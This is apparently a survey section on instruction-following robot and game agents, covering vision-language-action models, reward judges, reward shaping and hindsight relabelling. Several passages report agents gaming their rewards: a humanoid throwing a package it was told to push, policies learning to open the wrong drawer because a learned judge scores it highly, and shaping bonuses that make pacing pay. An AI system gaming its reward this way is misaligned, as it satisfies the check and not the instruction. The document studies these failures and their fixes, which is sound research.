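Current robot policies start from a vision-language model, which is pretrained on images and text. Developers train it further to output movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA cuts the image into patches and the sentence into word pieces, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through many layers of attention, each of which updates every token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that match it. The token for an image patch showing a torch can then carry the information that the instruction mentions a torch. Attention can single out one place in the image, whereas a gate scales a whole feature map at once.

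π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, also has action tokens, which gather information from both the image and the instruction. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, these tokens start as random noise, and the model refines them over several steps into a short sequence of movements. At each step it predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the movements should change, and takes a small step of size δ that way:

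A ← A + δ v

To train such a model, developers mix a demonstrated movement a₁ with random noise a₀ in varying proportions. The network must predict the difference a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the image and the instruction. If the demonstrated value is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, it should predict 0.8. Ten steps of size 0.1 would then add 0.08 each and move the value from 0.2 to 1.0.

This is imitation, since the network learns to reproduce what a person made the robot do, without a reward. Reinforcement learning usually follows as a second stage, if at all. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central tool for improving VLAs after imitation. One of the paper's examples is π*0.6, a successor to π0.5 that keeps learning from its own deployment and from corrections.

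*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot system, which divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans tasks of several minutes and leaves the movements to the VLA. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid walked to the table, picked up the can and carried it to the bin. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Parada does not say which parts of the system learned by imitation and which by reinforcement learning.

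### Agents that play video games

Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) plays commercial 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The first version, announced in 2024, followed short commands such as "Go to the campfire". *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) replaced the agent's core with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, which writes its key presses and mouse movements as text.

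Most of the training data came from people. In one arrangement, a "Setter" watched the game and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who played. In another, people played freely and afterwards described what they had done. Gemini then added examples of reasoning and dialogue to a small part of the recordings. The agent first learned to imitate this data, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point in a game, an instruction and an automatic check for success.

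SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it trained on, and performs nearly as well as people who have experience with those games and face the same time limits. It also inherits much of Gemini's command of language. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was all in English, and when told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it goes to the red one.

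Understanding language is not enough to make a model play well. Without the gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Training on gameplay also weakened the model's other skills. After both stages, the agent scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test, losses the SIMA Team considers modest. SIMA 2 was still the current version in August 2026, when Moufarek and Bolton, in *From Atari to EVE Online*, described plans to begin research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game where agents would have to remember and plan over much longer periods.

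### Writing a plan first

SIMA 2 learned its basic skills from recordings that are expensive to collect. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) used no such recordings for SuperIgor, the system they present in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*. A language model turns the instruction into a plan, and a policy trained from scratch learns to carry out the steps. They tested it in CrafText, a game of gathering and crafting in which "craft a furnace" requires a wooden pickaxe and some stone that the instruction doesn't mention.

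The 14-billion-parameter language model first lists all the subtasks it can find in the instructions. It then predicts which subtasks must come before others and writes several alternative plans for each instruction. The policy receives one step of a plan at a time and must itself determine when that step is done and move to the next. It receives a reward only when it has completed the whole plan.

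With rewards this sparse, the order of training matters. The policy starts with plans that contain a single skill. A skill counts as mastered when the policy's success rate on it passes a threshold. The policy may practise any plan with at most one unmastered skill. Afterwards the researchers run every plan many times and fine-tune the language model to prefer the plans that worked better. They ran this cycle twice, with 2.5 billion steps of practice each time.

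The trained agents succeeded on 34% to 44% of instructions with one goal, while agents that received the instruction directly succeeded on 10% to 19%. An attempt fails if the agent achieves anything that the instruction did not ask for. One of the direct agents used a pretrained sentence encoder, so the encoder alone did not solve the problem. On instructions with several goals, the trained agents succeeded on 21% and the direct agents on 8%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference (20%).

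Agents with plans written by people did better, with 43% success on several goals. On new combinations of goals, their success fell to about 22%, and SuperIgor's fell to between 12% and 17%. Volovikova and colleagues conclude that SuperIgor agents generalise better because their success fell less, but the agents with human plans still succeeded more often. Most of SuperIgor's gain seems to come from the structure of its training. After one cycle, success on single goals was 35% with the full method, 8% without introducing skills gradually and 6% without the guesses about what must come first. Teaching the language model which plans work had a smaller effect, raising success after the second cycle from 39% to 45%.

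### Learning which wording works

Whether a trained policy can follow an instruction may depend on the wording. Robot demonstrations mostly come with short, repetitive instructions about everyday objects, so a vision-language-action model (VLA) may fail at "put champagne glass on plate" but succeed when the glass is called "the tall white glass". Shodiev and colleagues therefore left the VLA unchanged and trained a second model to rephrase its instructions.

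The second model, a rephraser with 9 billion parameters, receives the first image and the person's instruction, and writes one short command that stays in force for the whole attempt. It learns by GRPO, which here compares how well the robot does with several commands for the same scene. If the commands differ only in grammar, the robot tends to do the same thing each time, and the rephraser then learns nothing from the comparison. Guidelines therefore steer the rephraser towards differences the robot can use, such as colour, shape and position.

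The largest gains came in tests where the robot had to place an object on a board with a particular symbol. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 24.4% with the original instructions to 63.9% with the learned commands, and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, rose from 18.3% to 40.0%. With the guidelines but no reinforcement learning, OpenVLA reached only 34.6%, so most of its improvement came from trying commands out on the robot. When the instruction already named a colour, π0 gained nothing. In scenes with several candidate objects, success rose by only about 6 or 7 points, probably because clumsy movements and distracting objects caused many of the failures.

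A rephraser rewarded for success might drift towards easier tasks. Shodiev and colleagues used a model to check 6,416 commands and found that 98.9% kept both the object and its destination. However, the rephraser was trained from the same base model, so the check may miss some of its errors. Better evidence that the commands are useful comes from a test on a physical robot arm with a different VLA, where the rephraser, without further training, raised the number of attempts that reached the target from 26 to 38 out of 50.

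### Policies that ignore the words

Better wording cannot help if the policy pays no attention to it. A VLA can reach this state through ordinary training, because people usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the picture alone is enough to predict the movement. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as an inequality:

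I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. This uncertainty is 2 bits if four equally likely tasks share a scene, and zero if each scene has only one task. When it is zero, the model cannot learn to use the words from the training data.

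Lian and colleagues confirmed this by training a VLA with and without instructions on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. In the three parts of LIBERO where each scene has one task, the model without instructions succeeded on 86% to almost 100% of attempts, close to the model with instructions. In the fourth part, where several tasks share a scene, it succeeded on only 9.8% of attempts, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

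A model that can succeed without instructions may still use them when it has them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained VLAs do so by keeping the familiar LIBERO scenes and asking for a different task that was possible in them. The first two columns of the table give success on the original tasks, and the last two show what the models did when the instruction changed.

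| Model | Original task, with words | Original task, no words | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so lack of skill explains part of the failure, but not why π0.5 carried out the old task in three out of five attempts. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. Instructions with a prohibition are harder still. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Tell Robot What Not to Do* that π0.5 followed only 2.6% of them before special training.

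π0 does not fit the simple account. It does badly without words, so it must be using them, and yet it fails at new instructions too. Zhang, Li and colleagues offer an explanation. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the models went almost every time to the place where the object had been in training. They then left the scene alone and asked for a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the place that belonged to the scene's usual task. π0, a variant of it and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been in its own training scenes. For these models the name of an object works like an address. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar habit, in which "red" sets off a downward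 movement because the red object was at the bottom during training.

π0.5 was the exception among the six, since it sometimes found the object in its new place. Zhang, Li and colleagues used it to trace how the instruction reaches the arm. One route is indirect, through image tokens that have picked up the object's name. The other runs straight from the instruction to the action tokens. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. When they blocked the indirect route, it never did. When they blocked the direct one, it succeeded 64 times. The model can therefore locate the object, but the direct route often pulls the arm back to the old address. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route did almost no harm (199 of 200), because there both routes lead to the same place. This is why a test on familiar scenes cannot reveal the problem.

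The tests also suggest remedies. Fang and colleagues compute the movement with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 gives the words more weight. This raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model predicted the movement without the words. The gain may be small because the formula strengthens every effect of the instruction, including its pull towards the object's old position. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead strengthen the indirect route and remove the effect of the direct one, which raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Lian and colleagues add a training term that favours actions from which one could guess the instruction. In a simulated test unlike the training scenes, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Their LIBERO experiment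 also suggests that recording several tasks in every scene could help without a new method, because the model would then need the words to predict the movement.

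## Judging whether an instruction was carried out

A robot policy that learns by imitation has recorded movements to copy, but one that learns by reinforcement needs a reward. An instruction such as "open the cabinet" does not contain one, so a program, a person or another model has to look at what the robot did and decide whether it carried out the instruction.

### Checkers written by hand

On the grid with three coloured squares, a checker can be one line of code that gives a reward of 1 if the instruction names red and the agent is on the red square. Such a program reads the simulator's exact state, so it makes no mistakes about what happened, and researchers use similar programs to test each part of a logical goal. But checkers become harder to write as the language grows. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the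 example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the board and face any way, with irrelevant blue blocks around it. Even simple words can be ambiguous, such as whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. The paper's own checker uses an arbitrary rule that only the square immediately above counts.

A physical robot has no exact state for a checker to read. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions fragile checkers that track coloured pixels in part of a camera image.

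When a judge is sometimes wrong, how much its errors matter depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 45 of the 50 successes and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 failures. Only about 49% of the rewarded attempts are real successes, even though the judge is right about nearly 95% of all attempts. If half the attempts succeeded, about 95% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes. False rewards therefore make up the largest share of rewards early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. The calculation assumes that the judge accepts a fixed 5% of failures, but a learning agent will produce more of the kinds of failure that earn a reward.

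### A judge that learns alongside the policy

Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the checker with a neural network in a method called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). The network learns from examples that each pair an instruction with a picture of a state that fulfils it, without showing how to reach that state.

They tested AGILE on a 5-by-5 grid with blocks of three shapes and three colours, which the agent can pick up and drop. The 990 instructions came from a small formal language and had meanings like "put a red circle above a blue square". The judging network, called the discriminator, takes an instruction c and a state s and outputs D(c, s), the probability that the state fulfils the instruction. The policy earns a reward of 1 at every step where D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimize

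L = average of −log D(c, s) over the example pairs + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over states the policy reached

The first term is small when D is near 1 for the examples, and the second is small when D is near 0 for the policy's states. The two networks improve in response to each other. Early on, the discriminator might accept any board with a red circle next to something blue. Once the policy produces many such boards, the discriminator learns to reject them as negative examples, so the policy has to come closer to what the instruction means.

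The second term treats everything the policy does as a failure, which becomes less true as the policy improves. Suppose a share q of the policy's states are real goal states that look just like the examples. The output that minimizes L for these states is 1 / (1 + q). This is 1 when the policy never succeeds and 0.67 when half its states are goal states. It approaches 0.5, the threshold for a reward, as q approaches 1. A policy that succeeded all the time would therefore stop being rewarded for success and get worse.

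To correct for this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the policy's states by D, discard the top 75%, where the real successes are likely to be, and use the rest as negative examples. This also discards near misses, from which the discriminator could learn the most. When they discarded fewer states, learning started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps, whereas it remained stable when they discarded 75%.

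The AGILE agent reached 99.5% success and did as well on instructions held back from training. It also learned faster than an agent trained by the same algorithm with a perfect hand-written checker. That agent needed an extra training task to catch up. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's early mistakes helped. Its false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% at first, so the agent earned rewards easily and faced a stricter standard later. False rewards may do little harm if the judge keeps learning from the agent's behaviour and stops giving them, which a judge that no longer learns cannot do.

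AGILE needs many examples. The agent reached 60% success with 8,000 pairs, and the best results took about 130,000. A program generated these pairs, but in most real settings people would have to supply them. The discriminator could be reused when the environment changed, because the instructions still meant the same thing. When the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old discriminator raised it to 69.3%.

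In a second task the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a snake. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct end states. Nobody wrote a program to check for them, so people inspected 200 attempts and found 58% correct. The agent succeeded on 92% of boards with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

### Rewarding partial progress

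A judge that checks only whether the agent has reached the goal can leave the reward sparse. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before it earns its first points, for picking up a key. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained a standard agent on more than 200 million frames of the game, and it still scored nothing. Designers can also reward progress along the way, which is called reward shaping.

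An agent then received a list of instructions, beginning with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". One network turned two recent frames into ten numbers, and another turned the current instruction into ten numbers. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gave a single number. If it was positive, the instruction counted as done, and the agent received a small bonus and the next instruction. The agent scored 500 points after 10 million frames and 3,500 after 60 million, compared with 2,500 for the best entry on a public leaderboard.

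Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the other agents had no instructions. An agent with a bonus for novelty instead of instructions had scored 6,600, though after 100 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues' agent also received the instructions as an input to its policy, so the bonus for carrying them out may not explain the whole gain. The judge still depended on a hand-written checking program, which labelled the 15,000 frames it learned from.

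Bonuses can also distort what an agent learns. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, Kaplan and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for keeping the paddle under the ball. With this bonus and a penalty for losing a life, it learned much faster at first but ended up playing worse than an agent without them. One reason they give is that the ball later moves too fast for the paddle to follow.

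Even a sensible bonus can make the goal itself less attractive. Suppose the agent on the grid is two moves from the red square, and each move towards it earns 0.5. With γ at 0.9, walking straight there earns 0.5 + 0.45 in bonuses and 0.9 for the goal, or 1.85 in total. Stepping forward and back for all 25 moves earns about 2.5, so the best policy is now to pace. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and a move from s to s′ earns

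F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0.5 on the square next to the goal and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto that square earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and stepping back costs 0.5, which discounts to 0.45. Pacing therefore earns nothing. The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a whole attempt, each potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and discounting makes the two equal. Only the first and last potentials remain:

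Σₜ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task.

The potential still affects learning, because the agent receives the 0.45 immediately instead of waiting for a success. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the agent makes the same updates as it would without bonuses if its action values started at the potentials instead of at zero. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

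In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) computed the potential from a sentence. They cut recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge into three-second clips and paid online workers to describe what the player should do, which gave 6,870 descriptions. Their network, LEARN, takes a sentence and the share of time the player spent on each of the 18 possible actions, but not the screen image, and estimates the probability that the sentence and the actions are related. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", frequent jumping and moving left should raise this probability.

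The potential is the probability of "related" minus that of "unrelated". If the probability of "related" rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with γ at 0.99 the bonus is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2, or about 0.2. The potential depends on the agent's past actions as well as its position. Goyal and colleagues treated the running count of actions as part of the state and showed that the guarantee still holds.

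They tested LEARN on 15 tasks in the game, with three descriptions of each. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language bonus had completed a task 1,529 times on average and agents without it 903 times, a gain of about 69% (the paper gives 60%). The bonus sped up learning on 11 tasks, made no clear difference on three and slowed it on one. On that task LEARN had linked the descriptions to the wrong actions, probably because players usually jump while moving sideways and describe all such moves as jumping. The guarantee means that a bad judge doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still slow learning. Because LEARN compares instructions only with actions, it cannot use an instruction like "avoid the skulls".

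### Reward code written by language models

In a simulator, a language model can write the reward function as a program that reads the positions of objects directly. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes the best-known system, Eureka. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then trains agents on the reward functions the model writes. It returns a summary of the training statistics so that the model can revise the functions. Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

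Without this kind of search, the code is unreliable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a small language model write code for extra rewards in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles with sparse rewards. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, 64.4% of attempts succeeded without extra rewards, but only 38.2% succeeded with the model's first version. The programs commonly gave bonuses that accumulated whether or not the agent finished, or misread the simulator's data. They were not required to use the potential-based form, so the extra rewards could have changed which policy was best.

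Wang and colleagues treated this as debugging. They trained an agent briefly on each reward function and looked for warning signs, such as an average reward above 0.5 with success below 20%. They then sent the code and the warnings back to the language model to be revised. On the larger board of DoorKey, a puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the success rate was 97.6% with the revised code, compared with 2.3% without extra rewards. On LavaGap, the revised code reached 54.4%, which was still lower than the success rate without extra rewards. Much of the benefit may come from telling the model about common faults. When the first request already listed them and fully described the simulator's data, revision brought no statistically clear gain in any of six comparisons across three language models.

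A high success rate can also hide bad behaviour. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. A throw and a push look the same in training statistics if both end at the target. The team's system splits the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model watch videos of the trained agent. The model scores each step, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. On four humanoid tasks, this gave about the same success as Eureka, with behaviour closer to the instructions. However, GPT-4.1 rated the behaviour and GPT-5 guided the revisions, and the two models may share preferences that a person would not.

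### Vision-language models as judges

A pretrained vision-language model can also judge attempts from a video and the instruction, without access to a simulator's state. Used without preparation, it tends to accept too many attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, clips of a robot putting a can in its place. The model accepted every clip that showed the task completed, but also 26.1% of those that didn't, often when the robot had only picked up the can. If it erred as often on whole attempts and 5% of them succeeded, only about 17% of its rewards would go to successful attempts. In a different task, fitting a nut onto a peg, a policy trained on such rewards earned more and more of them but never succeeded.

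Gumbsch and colleagues kept the model and changed its instruction. A second model repeatedly rewrote the text, and they kept each version that did better on three demonstrations by this score:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Because of the small weight, a false reward lowers the score far more than a missed success. An instruction that makes the judge reject every clip therefore scores 1.00 out of 1.01, so the researchers ran the search ten times and kept the best result. For the can, the judge accepted no unfinished clips with the new instruction and recognised 68.8% of the finished ones. These figures come from the demonstrations used in the search, where the only failures are successful attempts still in progress, so a learning policy could earn false rewards in other ways. The performance of trained policies is better evidence. On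 a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-made success test, and after about 100 attempts success was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

*VLAW* (2026), a system for training vision-language-action models, counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives in a check of 40 attempts. A strict threshold does not help when the judge assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as asked. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, a 2026 paper on the ROBORMBENCH benchmark, reports that paraphrasing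 the instruction can reverse the judgement of the same attempt.

Whether such a judge helps or harms can depend on the task. *Large Reward Models* (2026) tests two methods on physical robots: ordinary imitation, and a version that gives more weight to data that a judge rates as showing more progress. The table shows success over 60 trials.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Weighted by unprepared Qwen3-VL | Weighted by a specialised judge |
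|---|---|---|---|
| Put a giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Put a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The off-the-shelf model helped a great deal in the tissue task but hurt performance in the drawer task. The judge that its developers had trained to score robots helped in all four tasks.

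### When real and false successes rise together

Specialised judges also make errors, and the usual tests can miss them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model built to score robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. With rewards based on the simulator's exact state, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

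Robometer had also passed a test of accuracy, scoring a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. Most of those failures achieved very little, so they were easy to reject. When the failure was an attempt on the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Like the robot policies that ignore the object's name, it recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

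Training amplifies this error even though Robometer gives successes a slightly higher score. Luo and colleagues explain why with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward r:

new probability ∝ initial probability × exp(r / β)

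A smaller β means a weaker penalty. At the start, 17% of attempts succeeded (average score 0.64), 14% opened the wrong drawer (0.61) and 69% failed in other ways (about 0.18). If every attempt received its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%, while other failures would become less common. The measured rates were 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it is a failure.

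The researchers can check this before training by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labeling the outcomes and seeing whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they compete with. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and they had predicted seven of the results in advance. In one study, where the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%.

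The problem also carried over to a physical robot, where Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Training more gently only slows the increase. Instead, after each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place, render the images again and use Robometer to score those. In the new images, opening the wrong drawer looks like doing nothing. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot and succeeded about as often as before. The method needs no human labels, but the training has to take place in a simulator, where a program can move the objects back.

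## Learning from a teacher's description of what the agent did instead

When a robot opens the wrong drawer, an accurate judge gives it no reward. But the same attempt would have been a success if someone had asked for that drawer. If a teacher describes what the robot did, instead of only saying that it failed, the robot can learn from the attempt.

### Replaying a miss as a success

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this idea, hindsight relabelling, under the name hindsight experience replay. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little or nothing from the miss, but a person can conclude that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

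The agent stores each move in its replay buffer once with the original goal and reward, and at least once more with a goal that the attempt did achieve and the reward recomputed for that goal. This works because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do, so a step to the left changes the board in the same way whatever the agent was trying to reach. The method requires an "off-policy" algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

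It also requires a suitable goal for every outcome. Let f(s, g) be 1 if state s satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise. The method assumes a function m that turns any state into a goal which that state satisfies:

f(s, m(s)) = 1 for every state s

For a robot arm whose goals are positions for an object, m simply returns the object's final position. In the puzzle where the agent must flip switches to match a pattern, the final pattern is already a possible goal. Relabelling raised the number of switches DQN could handle from 13 to 50. On three simulated arm tasks (pushing a box, lifting it, and sliding a puck to a spot out of reach), a standard algorithm solved none without relabelling and nearly all with it. Relabelling worked best when the substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same attempt. Simple rewards for moving the object closer to its target did not work, with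 or without relabelling, and sometimes taught the arm not to touch the object.

Sentences do not come with such a function. An agent with a camera could treat every image as a goal, but "Go to the blue torch" covers countless images of the torch at close range, and no single image shows that the torch is what matters. So someone still has to look at the outcome and supply the sentence.

### A teacher who names the outcome

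Chan and colleagues give this job to a teacher. They call its words "advice", although the words describe what happened and don't recommend an action. Their algorithm, ACTRCE, repeats five steps:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state.
2. Let the agent act under g until the attempt ends, with some random moves for exploration.
3. Ask each teacher for a sentence g′ about the final state, or about the whole attempt if the agent sees only part of its world.
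4. Recompute the reward of every move under g′, and store the moves with g′ as their goal.
5. Train the network on a random sample from the buffer.

Suppose the instruction is "Go to the armor", but on its twelfth move the agent walks into a blue torch, which ends the attempt. All 12 rewards are 0. A teacher then describes the attempt with a new instruction, "Go to the blue torch", which changes the twelfth reward to 1 and leaves the other 11 at 0. Q-learning can use this reward to raise the value of the last move, which would have stayed the same with the original rewards.

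A second teacher names an object that the agent did not reach, say "Go to the red pillar", and the same 12 moves enter the buffer again with a reward of 0. The images and actions are identical in the two copies, so the network has to use the words to predict 1 for one copy and 0 for the other, which helps with grounding. The network also uses the same weights for all instructions, so what it learns about walking up to a torch can help it walk up to the armor.

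Chan and colleagues tested ACTRCE with the gated network in the Doom rooms described earlier. The hardest version had seven objects in random places in an enlarged room. The table shows how often the agent reached the right object, both for instructions it had trained on and for new combinations of familiar words.

| Descriptions from the teacher | Trained instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
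| None | 8% | 6.5% |
| In the first 1% of training frames | 73% | 66% |
| In the first 10% | 75% | 74% |
| Throughout | 80% | 76% |

In a smaller room with five objects, DQN learned without a teacher and reached 73% after 16 million frames, compared with 83% for ACTRCE. The descriptions therefore help most when the agent almost never succeeds by chance.

The 80% owes more to relabelling than to language. An agent that received each instruction as a one-hot code, which contains no information about its words, also reached 80% on the trained instructions. The words helped with new instructions, which the one-hot agent could not follow. With a pretrained sentence encoder, the agent could even handle words it had never seen in training. When Chan and colleagues replaced a word in each instruction with a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red" or "cranium" for "skull", it still succeeded 66% of the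 time.

All these figures are averages over only two training runs. The teacher was a program that read the simulator's state, so it described every outcome correctly and immediately. The 1% result may still mean a lot of work for a person, although Chan and colleagues take it as a sign that the method is practical. If training lasted 16 million frames, as with five objects, 1% would be 160,000 frames, or more than 5,000 attempts of up to 30 moves.

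### Describing outcomes nobody wanted

On the grid with lava, the agent's instructions only ever name the three goal squares, but its attempts often end in lava. Chan and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher that treat such attempts differently:

- An optimistic teacher speaks only if the agent has reached one of the goal squares.
- A knowledgeable teacher describes every outcome, including "Reach red lava".
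- A discouraging teacher names a goal square that the agent did not reach, and the attempt enters the buffer under that goal with a reward of 0.

They found that training needed some negative examples. If the buffer held only descriptions of success, the network could fit them by predicting a reward for every arrival, whatever the sentence said. So they paired the discouraging teacher with each of the other two.

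With three lava squares, the agent reached 83% success with the optimistic pair. With six, more attempts ended in lava, so the optimistic teacher gave fewer descriptions, and the agent reached only 63% after 32 million frames. The knowledgeable pair reached 80% on the same board because it described every attempt that ended in lava.

To test whether practice at reaching lava also helps an agent reach goals, Chan and colleagues first trained agents for 5 million frames with a "pessimistic" teacher, who spoke only after undesired outcomes. They then switched to the optimistic pair. These agents learned to reach the goal squares much faster than agents without the first phase, even though no goal from that phase appeared in the second. With three lava squares they learned fastest, and with six they kept pace with agents that had a knowledgeable teacher throughout. The two tasks have a lot in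 common, since both require steering to a chosen square and "red" means the same thing in "red lava" and "red goal". The first phase also gave these agents extra practice, but DQN without a teacher learned nothing on these boards, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Agents that learn to describe themselves

Outside a simulator, no program can look up what happened, and people may not want to describe thousands of failures. An agent can do without a teacher if it learns to write the descriptions from its own successes. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) tried this in a grid room with ten objects, where a typical instruction was "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". Whenever the agent earned a reward, the instruction correctly described the result, so these pairs of final state and instruction were used to train a second network to produce the instruction from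 the state. After a failure, this network wrote a new instruction, and the method stored the attempt in the replay buffer as a success at following it.

The generator came into use after 1,000 successes, when it got only about a fifth of instructions entirely right. Better descriptions made the agent more successful, and its successes gave the generator more examples. After 5 million steps, the generator was right 78% of the time, while plain DQN still had a success rate of about 10%. An agent with a perfect program as its teacher soon picked up the right object 40% of the time, and the agent with the learned generator did nearly as well.

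The generator learns from pairs collected when the agent succeeds, so this only works if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. *ETHER* (2023) identifies this as a major limitation, because without early successes the generator cannot start learning and relabelling cannot begin. Chan and colleagues' teacher does not need these early successes. Cideron and colleagues point out that the generator also cannot write instructions with "not" or "or", such as "Do not pick the red ball".

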